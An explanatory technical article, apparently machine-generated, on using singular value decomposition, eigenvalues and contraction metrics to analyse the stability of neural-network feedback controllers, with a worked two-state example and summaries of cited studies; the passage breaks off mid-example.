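# Singular value decomposition for analysing the stability of learned controllers

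## What do singular values measure in a control loop?

Singular value decomposition (SVD) factors a matrix into paired input and output directions, with a gain for each pair. Control engineers have long used it to determine how strongly a system with several inputs and outputs responds to an input, and which input direction produces the largest response. Researchers now also apply it to learned controllers. A learned controller, or policy, is a function, usually a neural network, that maps states or observations to actions. Its parameters come from training, such as on demonstrations or by trial and error in a simulator, rather than from a design calculation.

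Singular values measure how much a small error can grow in one pass round the control loop, and in which direction. Test error misses this growth because it measures how far the network's action lies from the right action one state at a time, and leaves out how an error affects the next input. A network can therefore have a low test error and still fail to stabilise the system. Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2022), in *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability*, trained networks to fly a simulated fixed-wing drone by fitting them to optimal flight paths. A surprisingly large fraction of the networks failed to stabilise the aircraft, despite good approximation accuracy. In one simulated flight, the drone tracked the optimal path closely, then suddenly lost stability and settled in the wrong steady state.

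An SVD needs a matrix, though, and neither a neural network nor a drone is one. The matrix comes from linearising the loop.

### From the loop to a matrix

Control engineers call the system under control the plant. In discrete time the plant is a function $f$ that takes the present state $x(t)$ and an action $u(t)$ to the next state. When a policy picks the action from the state, the two together form a closed loop:

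$$x(t+1) = f\big(x(t),\ \text{policy}(x(t))\big).$$

Suppose two copies of this loop start almost together, one at $x$ and the other at $x+\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small error. The policy sees a slightly different state in the second copy, so its action differs by about $K\delta$. Here $K$ is the policy Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each action with respect to each input. The plant then passes on two differences. The error in the state contributes $A\delta$, where $A$ holds the derivatives of $f$ with respect to the state, and the difference in the action contributes $B(K\delta)$, where $B$ holds the derivatives with respect to the action. Adding them gives the error one step later:

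$$\delta(t+1) \approx A\,\delta(t) + BK\,\delta(t) = J\,\delta(t), \qquad J = A + BK.$$

This is just the chain rule, and $J$ is the closed-loop Jacobian. Shah and Tiomkin (2026), in *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production*, write the same matrix as $f_x + f_u\pi_x$ and contrast it with the open-loop Jacobian $f_x$, which is $A$ alone. The open-loop matrix governs an error when the actions follow a fixed schedule and do not respond to it. (Many control texts write the feedback law with a minus sign, so that the loop matrix becomes $A-BK$. Only the sign convention differs.)

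The approximation drops terms of the order of $\|\delta\|^2$, so $J$ describes small errors well but may not describe large ones at all. $J$ is also calculated at a single state, so the same matrix applies at every step at an equilibrium but changes from step to step along a moving trajectory. A standard trained network may not bring the plant to rest exactly at the goal, so Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues used a root-finding algorithm to find the actual resting point nearby and evaluated the Jacobian there. They worked in continuous time, where the formula for the matrix is the same but stability requires its eigenvalues to have negative real parts. In discrete time, the eigenvalues must have absolute values below one.

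Many networks use activation functions made of straight pieces, such as the leaky ReLU. *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees* (2020) uses the fact that such a network is a piecewise affine map, which applies one linear map plus a constant in each region. Its closed loop with a linear plant is then piecewise affine too. Within a region, $J$ is exact. At a boundary between regions, $J$ can jump, which an analysis at one state does not detect.

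### A small example

Two state coordinates and one action are enough to show most of what follows. Take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&2\\0&1.3\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad K=\begin{pmatrix}0&-0.5\end{pmatrix},\quad J=A+BK=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&2\\0&0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

Without control, an error in the second coordinate grows by 30% per step, and each step also adds twice that error to the first coordinate. The policy's single action is −0.5 times the second coordinate, which makes the error in that coordinate shrink by 20% per step instead. The factor of two doesn't change, because the action has no direct effect on the first coordinate.

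### The decomposition

Any real matrix $M$, square or not, has a singular value decomposition

$$M = U S V^{\mathsf T}.$$

The columns $v_1, v_2, \dots$ of $V$ are the input directions, and the columns $u_1, u_2, \dots$ of $U$ are the output directions. The vectors in each set have unit length and are perpendicular to one another. $S$ is zero except on its diagonal, which holds the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$. This gives $Mv_i = \sigma_i u_i$, so an input along $v_i$ produces an output along $u_i$, with its length multiplied by $\sigma_i$.

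All errors of length one form a circle in two dimensions and a sphere in three. The factor $V^{\mathsf T}$ rotates or reflects the sphere without changing its shape. $S$ then stretches or squeezes it along the coordinate axes into an ellipsoid, and $U$ rotates the ellipsoid into its final position. The singular values are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes.

For the example, $J$ turns the unit circle into a thin ellipse with half-axes of 2.31 and 0.31. The error that grows most is $v_1 = (0.37, 0.93)$, mostly in the second coordinate, and one step later it points along $u_1 = (0.95, 0.32)$, mostly in the first. A unit error along $v_2 = (0.93, -0.37)$ shrinks to less than a third of its length. (Flipping the signs of $v_i$ and $u_i$ together changes nothing, so two programs may return opposite vectors for the same matrix.)

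Two summary numbers recur in the literature. The spectral norm of $M$ is its largest singular value, and hence the greatest factor by which $M$ can lengthen any vector:

$$\|M\|_2 = \sigma_1 = \max_{\delta\neq 0} \frac{\|M\delta\|}{\|\delta\|}.$$

The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, and it measures how much the gain depends on direction. For $J$, it is about 7.4.

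What happens to an error that lies along none of the special directions? Rothauge, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems*, spell it out in a study of image classifiers. Write the error as a mixture $\delta = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$ of input directions. Each part gets its own gain, and since the output directions are at right angles, the length of the result is

$$\|M\delta\| = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \alpha_i^2\sigma_i^2}.$$

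So an error's size is multiplied by the full spectral norm only if all of the error lies along $v_1$. Rothauge and colleagues followed random noise and adversarial changes, which an algorithm had chosen to cause a misclassification, through networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. Both kinds of change were small and scaled to the same size. In the last stage of the network, the random changes shrank, while the adversarial ones grew sharply towards the end, where they had come to lie much closer to the input direction with the largest singular value. The spectral norm therefore describes a worst case, and the amplification of ordinary noise may always stay well below it.

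Rothauge and colleagues call a perturbation "unstable" in any direction whose singular value exceeds one. In control, "unstable" usually means growing in the long run. The two definitions can conflict, as in the example, which has a singular value of 2.31 but is stable in the usual sense.

### Why eigenvalues are not gains

Stability in the long run is a question about eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a square matrix is a direction that the matrix maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is the multiple. The spectral radius, $\rho(M)$, is the largest absolute eigenvalue. If the same $J$ acts at every step, the error after $t$ steps is $J^t\delta$, and it dies out for every starting $\delta$ exactly when $\rho(J)<1$. The eigenvalues of the example are 0.9 and 0.8, so every error dies out eventually. (For a nonlinear loop the same test at an equilibrium settles stability only in some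 neighbourhood, of a size that the test does not supply.)

It is tempting to read eigenvalues as gains too, and to conclude that no error in this loop can ever grow. The control textbook *Multivariable Feedback Control* has a blunt counterexample:

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}0&100\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 100 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$ has only zero eigenvalues, but it maps the input $(0,1)$ to the output $(100,0)$. An eigenvalue measures the gain only for an input whose direction the matrix preserves, and the large gain here is from the second coordinate to the first. The spectral norm, which is the largest singular value, measures the largest gain over all inputs, and for this matrix it is 100.

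The running example has a milder form of the same problem. The eigenvectors of $J$ are $(1, 0)$ and approximately $(1, -0.05)$, less than three degrees apart. Errors along either of them shrink, but because the two are so close, this tells us little about errors in other directions. An error along $(0.37, 0.93)$, for example, more than doubles in one step.

Normal matrices, those that commute with their transpose ($MM^{\mathsf T}=M^{\mathsf T}M$), do not have this problem. A normal matrix has a full set of orthogonal eigenvectors, its singular values are the absolute values of its eigenvalues, and its spectral norm equals its spectral radius. For a non-normal matrix, the spectral norm can be far larger than the spectral radius. $J$ is non-normal, since the top left entry is 4.81 in $JJ^{\mathsf T}$ but 0.81 in $J^{\mathsf T}J$. The cause is the coupling of 2 between the coordinates. If it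 were zero, the singular values would be 0.9 and 0.8, equal to the eigenvalues. The singular values of $J$ alone do not determine whether growth in one step leads to more growth in the following steps.

*Multivariable Feedback Control* gives two more reasons for preferring singular values as a measure of gain. First, eigenvalues exist only for square matrices, which rules them out for most policies, since a robot rarely has as many actions as state coordinates. Second, the spectral radius is not a matrix norm, because it does not satisfy the required inequality $\|G_1G_2\|\le\|G_1\|\,\|G_2\|$, which lets us multiply bounds on the parts of a loop to get a bound on the whole. For example, the matrix $G$ above and its transpose both have spectral radius zero, but their product has spectral radius 10,000.

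The practical motive for using singular values came from plants with several inputs and outputs. With one input and one output, the gain at a given frequency is a single number. With more, it depends on the direction of the input, sometimes strongly. The textbook's example is a distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture. Raising one of its two inputs while lowering the other by a similar amount has a steady-state gain of 197.2. Raising both together has a gain of only 1.39, because the two inputs counteract each other. The condition number, which is the ratio of these gains, is about 142. The weak direction can't be seen from any single entry of the plant's matrix, because all four are between 86 and 110 in size.

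The textbook's other illustration, a shopping cart with fixed wheels, shows why singular values matter for control. Moving the cart sideways takes a hard shove. If the person pushing has misjudged, even slightly, which way the cart points, part of that shove goes forwards, where the cart rolls freely, and it shoots off. Similarly, a controller that has to push hard in a direction where the system responds weakly is vulnerable to small errors about direction. Control engineers therefore compute singular values at each frequency of the input, and the same practice applies to questions about model error.

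Unlike eigenvalues, singular values depend on the units chosen for the state. They compare the lengths of vectors, and the length of a vector that mixes metres with radians per second changes with the units. A spectral norm for a robot therefore means little unless the reader knows how the state was scaled. The textbook scaled the variables before computing the distillation figures.

### Which matrix to decompose

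A control loop involves several matrices, and their singular values measure different things. The policy Jacobian is the easiest to get. In the example, $K=(0,-0.5)$ has one singular value, 0.5, which is the policy's gain. An error of size one in the second coordinate changes the action by 0.5, and an error in the first does not change it.

In *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026) trained policies that make simulated humanoids imitate recorded motions, from walking to backflips. They argue that a large policy Jacobian $K$ produces jittery, high-frequency joint motion, because small variations in the state cause large changes in the action, and that sensor noise makes this worse on a real robot. So they add a penalty to the training loss equal to the sum of the squared entries of $K$. This equals the sum of the squared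 singular values, so it penalises sensitivity in every direction, not only the most sensitive one.

A loop can be unstable even when $K$ is small. A policy that does nothing has $K=0$, so it incurs no sensitivity penalty, though the task reward keeps training away from it. In the example, this policy gives $J=A$, which has an eigenvalue of 1.3, so an error in the second coordinate grows nearly fourteenfold in ten steps. Flipping the sign of the original policy makes the loop even more unstable, yet leaves the singular value of $K$ unchanged.

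| Policy Jacobian $K$ | Gain of the policy | Singular values of $J$ | Eigenvalues of $J$ | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −0.5) | 0.5 | 2.31 and 0.31 | 0.9 and 0.8 | stable |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2.51 and 0.47 | 1.3 and 0.9 | unstable |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 2.78 and 0.58 | 1.8 and 0.9 | unstable |

The singular values of $K$ cannot distinguish good feedback from bad because they contain no information about the plant. Those of $J$ do include the plant, and they correctly give the growth of an error over one step. But the spectral norm is 2.31 for the stable loop and 2.51 for the do-nothing loop, and these values are too close to judge stability by. In this case, the eigenvalues of $J$ show whether the loop is stable.

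Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues ran this eigenvalue test on many trained networks. Their plant was an unstable fluid-like equation with 64 state coordinates and two actions, and they repeated the training ten times for each data set size. The closed-loop Jacobian passed only when standard networks had reached high test accuracy. They then designed networks whose policy Jacobian at the goal is fixed by construction. One version replaces the network's own Jacobian there, by subtracting it, with the gain of a linear quadratic regulator, the standard optimal controller for a linear plant. These networks are stable near the goal even when poorly trained, because only $A$, $B$ and $K$ determine stability there. They also brought the plant to the goal in all 100 simulations from the edge of the training region, though the Jacobian does not guarantee this.

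Another way to pick the wrong matrix is to take $A$ and $B$ from a model and forget that the policy will run on the real plant. *Making Koopman Control Guarantees Hold on Robots* (2026) deals with Koopman models, which describe a nonlinear system by a linear map on a longer vector of features. The paper splits the Jacobian of the deployed loop into a transition that the model predicts and a physical linearisation error. It finds that even when this error is zero, the deployed loop can be unstable, with a spectral radius above one, while the model's own loop is stable, with a spectral radius below one. This can happen when the model's loop carries an error out of the directions in feature space that correspond to changes in a real state.

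### Computing the singular values

For a small system, the computation is routine. Automatic differentiation, which every modern deep learning library includes, applies the chain rule to each operation of a program and returns derivatives that are exact up to rounding. Its forward mode takes a vector $v$ and returns the Jacobian-vector product $Mv$. Its reverse mode, which is used to train neural networks, takes a vector $w$ and returns the vector-Jacobian product $M^{\mathsf T}w$. Applying either mode to each unit vector in turn gives the whole matrix, by columns in the forward mode and by rows in the reverse mode. For a policy with ten actions, ten reverse passes give all of $K$. If the simulator is also differentiable, the same method gives $A$ and $B$. A library routine then computes the full SVD in time that grows roughly with the cube of the matrix size, which is practical for a few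 hundred state coordinates.

Computing the Jacobian takes noticeable time when it is part of training. When Xie and colleagues penalised the Jacobian of an ordinary fully connected network, each training iteration became about 1.5 times slower. They avoided this with a network that takes the reference motion as input, not the character's state, and outputs a feedback matrix $K_t$ and an offset. The action is $K_t$ times the state, plus the offset and a reference pose, so the policy Jacobian is $K_t$ and is available without differentiation.

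When a policy is hard to differentiate, finite differences can estimate its sensitivity by shifting an input in both directions, running the policy each time, and dividing the difference between the two actions by the difference between the two inputs. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) uses this method to measure how a robot arm's motion depends on the observed position of an object, shifting that position 5 mm in each direction at 200 states taken from demonstrations. For a diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually removing random noise, both runs start from the same noise so that the difference reflects only the shift, and the result is averaged over eight noise draws. The comparison between policies excludes states where the action is close to its limit, because clipping reduces the measured sensitivity and would make the singular values misleadingly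 small.

For large systems, the size of the matrix is a problem, since 100,000 inputs and as many outputs give it ten billion entries. Rothauge and colleagues had this problem with their image networks and avoided forming the matrix. They instead programmed the products of the Jacobian and of its transpose with arbitrary vectors, which is all that an iterative SVD requires. The simplest iterative method, power iteration, uses the identity $M^{\mathsf T}M = V S^{\mathsf T}S V^{\mathsf T}$, which shows that the input directions of $M$ are eigenvectors of $M^{\mathsf T}M$, with the squared singular values as eigenvalues. Repeatedly multiplying a vector by $M^{\mathsf T}M$ therefore magnifies its component along $v_1$ faster than any other component.

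1. Draw a random vector $v$ with as many entries as $M$ has columns, and scale it to length one.
2. Compute $w = Mv$ with a Jacobian-vector product. The length of $w$ is the current estimate of $\sigma_1$.
3. Compute $z = M^{\mathsf T}w$ with a vector-Jacobian product.
4. Replace $v$ by $z/\|z\|$.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the estimate no longer changes by more than a chosen tolerance.
6. Return $\|w\|$ as the spectral norm, $v$ as the input direction and $w/\|w\|$ as the output direction.

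For the closed loop, step 2 computes $Av + B(Kv)$, with one pass through the policy and then one through the plant. Step 3 applies the transposes in reverse order to compute $A^{\mathsf T}w + K^{\mathsf T}(B^{\mathsf T}w)$. In the running example, starting from $v=(1,0)$, the successive estimates are 0.900, 2.311 and 2.314, and the third is correct to three decimals.

Power iteration converges this quickly because each round multiplies the unwanted part of $v$, relative to the wanted part, by $(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)^2$, which is about 1/55 here. When the two largest singular values are close together, this factor is near one and the method converges slowly, although the estimate of $\sigma_1$ may be accurate enough to use well before the estimate of the direction is. Each estimate of $\sigma_1$ is the gain for one particular input, so apart from rounding it can never exceed the true spectral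 norm. Stopping early therefore underestimates the worst-case gain and makes the loop look safer than it is.

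## When does a singular value below one prove stability?

A spectral norm below one at a single state means that no small error there can grow in the next step. If the norm stays below a fixed bound less than one throughout a suitable region, the same is true of large errors and all later steps. Control theorists call this property contraction, in which any two nearby trajectories approach each other at an exponential rate under some measure of distance.

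The proof is short. Write $F(x)=f(x,\text{policy}(x))$ for one step of the closed loop, so that $J(x)$ is the Jacobian of $F$ at $x$. Let $R$ be a convex region of states, which means that the straight line between any two states in $R$ stays in $R$. Suppose that trajectories never leave $R$, and that $\|J(x)\|_2\le c$ at every state in $R$, for some $c<1$. Now take two states $x$ and $y$ in $R$ and move along the line between them, $p(s)=y+s(x-y)$. By the chain rule $F(p(s))$ changes at the rate $J(p(s))(x-y)$, so

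$$\|F(x)-F(y)\| = \left\|\int_0^1 J(p(s))\,(x-y)\,ds\right\| \le c\,\|x-y\|.$$

The next two states also lie in $R$, so the same argument applies again, and after $t$ steps the distance is at most $c^t$ times the initial distance.

Convexity keeps the line inside the region where the bound on $J$ holds. The other assumption, that trajectories stay in $R$, holds automatically for a ball centred on an equilibrium, because every step brings the state closer to the centre. If the equilibrium is not exactly at the goal $x_0$, trajectories still stay in a ball of radius $r$ around $x_0$ as long as one step from $x_0$ moves the state by no more than $(1-c)r$. The ball then contains exactly one equilibrium, and every trajectory that starts in the ball converges to it.

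Contraction also limits the effect of disturbances. Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021), in *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control*, a tutorial on the subject, give a bound that in the present setting reads

$$\text{distance after } t \text{ steps} \;\le\; c^t\,(\text{initial distance}) + \frac{1-c^t}{1-c}\,d,$$

where $d$ is the largest push that the state receives in any step. With $c=0.9$ and pushes of at most 0.01, the disturbed trajectory ends up within 0.1 of the undisturbed one. The tutorial treats a network's approximation error as one more disturbance. So if the ideal controller makes the loop contract, a network that imitates it to within a known error everywhere stays within a proportional distance of the ideal trajectory.

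(In continuous time a different number matters. Over a short time $h$ the loop's map is roughly $I+hJ$, and its spectral norm is below one when all the eigenvalues of the symmetric part, $(J+J^{\mathsf T})/2$, are negative. The singular values of $J$ itself can be as large as they like.)

### At an equilibrium, eigenvalues are enough

This test is sufficient for stability but not necessary. The running example fails it, with a spectral norm of 2.31, but is still stable. At an equilibrium, a spectral radius below one is enough, which is a weaker condition.

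The reason is Gelfand's formula, which relates the spectral radius to the norms of high powers of a matrix. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) uses it for networks that pass their output through the same layers again and again, which is mathematically the same situation as a control loop. For any number $\alpha$ between $\rho(J)$ and one, there is a constant $C_\alpha$ such that

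$$\|J^t\|_2 \le C_\alpha\,\alpha^t \quad\text{for all } t.$$

The constant may be well above one, so errors may grow at first, but some power $J^N$ must have a spectral norm below one. In the running example, the first such $N$ is 29. $J^N$ is the Jacobian of $N$ steps of the loop at the equilibrium. If the loop is smooth, the $N$-step Jacobian varies continuously, so its norm stays below one in some small ball around the equilibrium, and the contraction proof applies to $N$ steps at a time. The eigenvalue test is therefore equivalent to applying the singular-value test to $N$ steps at once, for some $N$.

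If the spectral radius exceeds one, almost every small error eventually drives the state away from the equilibrium, because the nearby starting states that stay near it form a set of zero volume. If it equals one, the linear test is inconclusive. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* points out that as an eigenvalue approaches $+1$, the matrix $J-I$ becomes nearly singular, and the equilibrium's position generally becomes extremely sensitive to the network's parameters. A little extra training could then move a controller's equilibrium a long way, even though the loop remains stable.

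### Choosing the units

Another advantage of eigenvalues is that they do not depend on units. If we change the state coordinates to $z=\Theta x$, where $\Theta$ is any invertible matrix, the closed-loop Jacobian $J$ becomes $\Theta J\Theta^{-1}$, which has the same eigenvalues as $J$ but generally different singular values.

Suppose someone measures the second coordinate of the running example in units 20 times finer, millimetres in place of units of 2 cm, say. The numbers in that coordinate become 20 times larger, and the loop becomes

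$$\Theta=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&20\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Theta J\Theta^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0&0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rescaled matrix has a spectral norm of 0.92, so the loop now passes the test, although the physical system is unchanged. The loop passes whenever the coupling between the coordinates satisfies $(\text{coupling})^2<(1-0.9^2)(1-0.8^2)$, so any scaling factor above about 7.65 is enough.

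| Units of the second coordinate | Coupling | Spectral norm | Spectral radius | Steps until the guarantee shows shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times coarser | 20 | 20.04 | 0.9 | never |
| original | 2 | 2.31 | 0.9 | never |
| 10 times finer | 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.9 | 71 |
| 20 times finer | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.9 | 37 |
| 100 times finer | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 45 |

The last column shows the drawback of choosing convenient units. The guarantee holds for lengths in the new coordinates, and converting it back to the original units multiplies the bound by the condition number of $\Theta$, which is 20 for units 20 times finer. In the original units, an error after $t$ steps is at most $20\times0.92^t$ times its initial size. This bound takes 37 steps to fall below one, while the true figure is 29. Units 100 times finer improve the rate slightly but increase the condition number. The condition number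 also multiplies the disturbance term in the bound of Tsukamoto and colleagues, so their optimisation method for choosing coordinates penalises large values of it.

A spectral norm below one throughout the region proves contraction, whichever units are used. No choice of coordinates can make the norm smaller than the spectral radius, so the norm at an unstable equilibrium is never below one. A norm above one is not by itself evidence of instability.

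### Coordinates and Lyapunov functions

Finding suitable coordinates amounts to finding a Lyapunov function, an old problem in control theory. A Lyapunov function is a function of the state that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every trajectory. For a linear loop, engineers usually look for a quadratic one, $V(\delta)=\delta^{\mathsf T}P\delta$, where $P$ is a positive definite matrix (symmetric, with positive eigenvalues).

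Now $\|\Theta J\Theta^{-1}\|_2<1$ means that $\|\Theta J\delta\|<\|\Theta\delta\|$ for every nonzero error $\delta$. Squaring both sides gives

$$\delta^{\mathsf T}J^{\mathsf T}PJ\,\delta < \delta^{\mathsf T}P\,\delta,\qquad P=\Theta^{\mathsf T}\Theta,$$

or, in the usual notation, $J^{\mathsf T}PJ-P\prec0$, where the symbol $\prec 0$ means that the matrix is negative definite. This is exactly the condition for $V$ to decrease at every step. Conversely, any positive definite $P$ factors as $\Theta^{\mathsf T}\Theta$, so every quadratic Lyapunov function supplies coordinates in which the largest singular value is below one. The two searches are the same search.

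In the example, the finer units correspond to a matrix $P$ with 1 and 400 on its diagonal:

$$J^{\mathsf T}PJ-P=\begin{pmatrix}-0.19&1.8\\1.8&-140\end{pmatrix},$$

which is negative definite. With $P=I$, the original units, the lower right entry would be $+3.64$ and the condition fails.

Such a $P$ exists whenever the spectral radius is below one. A standard way to find one is to solve the linear equation $J^{\mathsf T}PJ-P=-I$. In the example, this gives a valid $P$ but a contraction rate of only 0.9986 per step, compared with 0.92 for the simple change of units. Both prove stability, but only the change of units gives a useful bound on the speed of convergence. Tsukamoto and colleagues derive the corresponding rate in continuous time, which also gets worse as the largest eigenvalue of $P$ grows.

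Lyapunov functions need not be quadratic. In *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) train one neural network as the controller and another as the Lyapunov function. They divide each state coordinate by its largest allowed value before training, because inputs on very different scales slow training. They prove that the stability conditions hold in the scaled coordinates exactly when they hold in the original ones. Rescaling doesn't affect whether a Lyapunov function exists, though it can affect whether the ordinary length of the state is one.

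### Why eigenvalues fail along a trajectory

Since eigenvalues don't depend on units, why not compute them at every state along a trajectory and skip the search for coordinates? Consider a loop whose Jacobian alternates between

$$J_1=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad J_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

$J_1$ and $J_2$ both have spectral radius zero, so either one acting alone would erase every error in two steps. But $J_1$ takes an error of $(0,1)$ to $(2,0)$, and $J_2$ then takes it to $(0,4)$. If the two keep alternating, this error grows by a factor of four every two steps.

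The eigenvalue test fails because it describes repeated action by one matrix, whereas here the two matrices alternate. Each turns the error into the direction that the other amplifies. The singular values reveal the problem, since both matrices have a spectral norm of 2. Measuring the second coordinate in units $k$ times finer changes the norms to $2/k$ and $2k$, so one of them is still at least 2. More generally, no single $\Theta$ can bring both norms below one, because the product $J_2J_1$ has a spectral radius of 4 in any coordinates, and the product of the two norms is at least that large.

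Some stable loops also fail the test for every constant $\Theta$. For example, a loop with one state coordinate might multiply an error by 2 and by 0.25 at alternate steps. Errors halve every two steps, but the plain test fails at the first step, and a constant $\Theta$ doesn't help because a fixed change of units cancels out in one dimension. The loop can pass if the units depend on the state. If errors are scaled by about 0.35 after each growing step and by 1 after each shrinking step, every step multiplies the scaled error by about 0.71.

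Tsukamoto and colleagues state the general version. The coordinates $\Theta(x)$ vary smoothly with the state, and the condition compares lengths in the coordinates of the present state with lengths in those of the next:

$$\big\|\Theta(F(x))\,J(x)\,\Theta(x)^{-1}\big\|_2\le c<1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad J^{\mathsf T}M(F(x))\,J\preceq c^2M(x),$$

with $M=\Theta^{\mathsf T}\Theta$. The matrix function $M$ is a contraction metric. (The coordinates may also depend on time.) The proof follows the earlier one, except that it measures a path between the two states by adding up $\|\Theta(x)\,dx\|$ along its length. One step of the loop carries the path to a new path, at most $c$ times as long. To turn path length back into ordinary distance, the eigenvalues of $M$ must lie between two positive limits everywhere. Without them, a metric could make errors look small simply by using ever coarser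 units.

Contraction asks for more than convergence to an equilibrium. The tutorial's example in continuous time is

$$\dot x_1=-x_1+x_1x_2,\qquad \dot x_2=-x_1^2-x_2.$$

The squared distance to the origin shrinks at a constant relative rate, so every trajectory converges there. But near the state $(0,2)$, the derivative of $\dot x_1$ with respect to $x_1$ is $+1$, so two trajectories that differ slightly in $x_1$ at first move apart. Ordinary length can therefore be used to prove convergence to the origin but not contraction, which would require another metric. However, contraction does not require an equilibrium, so it suits a robot that follows a moving target.

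### Checking a whole region

The inequality is hard to establish for a neural controller because it must hold at every state, and there are infinitely many. Training a second network to represent the metric makes the search practical. Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2020), in *Neural Stochastic Contraction Metrics for Learning-based Control and Estimation*, compute good metrics at sampled states by convex optimisation and fit a network to them. The network outputs the entries of a triangular matrix $Y$, and the metric is $Y^{\mathsf T}Y$. They also use spectral normalization, which fixes the largest singular value of each weight matrix, to limit how abruptly the metric can change from one state to the next. Their theorem bounds the mean squared distance between trajectories under random disturbances, but it assumes that the matrix inequality holds at all states, and the fitted network is not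 guaranteed to satisfy it at states that have not been checked.

Two papers from 2025 try to close this gap. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* works in continuous time and bounds the Jacobian over a whole box of states. It uses interval bound propagation, which passes lower and upper limits on the inputs through the network layer by layer to get limits on the controller's output, every entry of the policy Jacobian, and the metric and its derivatives. If the contraction inequality holds for the worst combination of these limits, it holds everywhere in the box. The limits are often too loose for a large box, so the method divides the region into smaller boxes.

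*Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) introduces a condition that an existing neural network verifier can check directly, without the Jacobian or matrix inequalities. The condition also covers loops that are not smooth. The paper presents a verified metric for a pendulum under a neural controller as the first of its kind, which suggests that formal contraction proofs for humanoid robots are still far off.

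Stability is easier to prove if a small region is enough. Suppose that in some fixed coordinates the spectral norm of the Jacobian is $c_0<1$ at the equilibrium, and that the Jacobian changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Then the norm stays below one within a radius of $(1-c_0)/L$, and the contraction proof covers any slightly smaller ball. This radius is larger for policies whose Jacobian varies slowly. The formula gives the size of the region, whereas the eigenvalue test only shows that some ball exists.

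### Local tests on learned loops

Most people who check learned loops compute eigenvalues at an equilibrium and then run simulations. Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2021) compared the two checks on the same fluid-like plant, with 50 networks of each design, in *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability*. A controller failed the simulation check if any of its 100 runs from the edge of the training region ended far from the goal.

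The most informative result for the eigenvalue test comes from QRnet, a design that adds a learned correction to the linear quadratic regulator's estimate of future cost. Every QRnet passed the eigenvalue test, including those with little training data, but two of the 50 failed to stabilise the plant from all 100 starts. The test was still correct for these two, because it only covers stability near the equilibrium and the failures involved states far from it. In two newer designs, which also place the equilibrium exactly at the goal, all the controllers passed both checks.

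Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues also prove a result that explains why accurate networks can fail. If the network's largest action error over a region is small enough, trajectories that start near the goal end up within a distance proportional to that error, but they may not converge to the goal itself. Applying the theorem requires the true maximum error over the region, whereas a test set, even one with 66,060 points like theirs, gives only the maximum over its own points.

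Evidence from hardware is rarer. In *Control-Oriented Learning for Dynamic Tracking and Stability Analysis of Soft Pneumatic Actuators*, Kumar and Barth (2026) used the spectral radius to screen feedback gains before trying them on a soft robot arm made of three 3D-printed bellows that extend and bend under air pressure. From 500 seconds of recorded motion, they learned a nonlinear map from steady pressure to tip position and a linear model of the deviations from that map. The feedback law is conventional and responds to the position error and its running sum.

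The running sum is a form of memory, and memory belongs in the closed-loop Jacobian just as the plant's state does. (The same goes for the hidden state of a recurrent network.) With scaling constants absorbed into the gains $G_P$ and $G_I$, their matrix is

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}A-BG_PC & BG_I\\ -C & I\end{pmatrix},$$

where $C$ picks out the present deviation of the tip. The state has twelve coordinates: the last three deviations in three dimensions, and three running sums.

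Kumar and Barth drew gain matrices at random, computed the spectral radius, and ran the controllers on the arm while its tip followed a slow circle.

| Typical size of gains (error, running sum) | Predicted spectral radius | Behaviour of the arm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 10 | below 1 | stable tracking |
| 5 and 5 | close to 1 | oscillation |
| 10 and 1 | above 1 | rapid divergence, stopped early to prevent damage |

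The predictions match in all three cases, and the test clearly has practical value if it can prevent runs like the third. But these are representative runs, and the paper does not report how many predictions were right or wrong across all the random gains. It also says that the test may fail after large changes in operating point or as the material ages, and the model is based only on motion without contact or load.

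*Making Koopman Control Guarantees Hold on Robots* offers a broader check, though in simulation. For 129 trained models, its estimate of the deployed loop's spectral radius differed from a finite-difference calculation on the simulator by a median of 0.0002. The paper then tests the linear prediction on the nonlinear loop, with action limits on, by nudging the state away from equilibrium along the leading eigenvector and along four random directions, and simulating 3,000 steps. A run counts as stable if the error shrinks tenfold and as unstable if it grows a hundredfold. It stays undecided if the spectral radius is too close to one for either to happen in that time. This procedure is sensible for any learned loop because it takes little computation and shows whether the linearisation describes the deployed loop.

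### Kinks and saturation

A network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise, has no Jacobian at the boundaries between its linear pieces. *Making Koopman Control Guarantees Hold on Robots* therefore checks that each equilibrium lies off the boundaries, and reports a smallest distance of $1.1\times10^{-5}$. This is enough for the derivative to exist, but it leaves only a small neighbourhood in which the network stays on the same linear piece.

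If an equilibrium lies exactly on a boundary, testing the eigenvalues on both sides isn't enough. Here is a small example. Let

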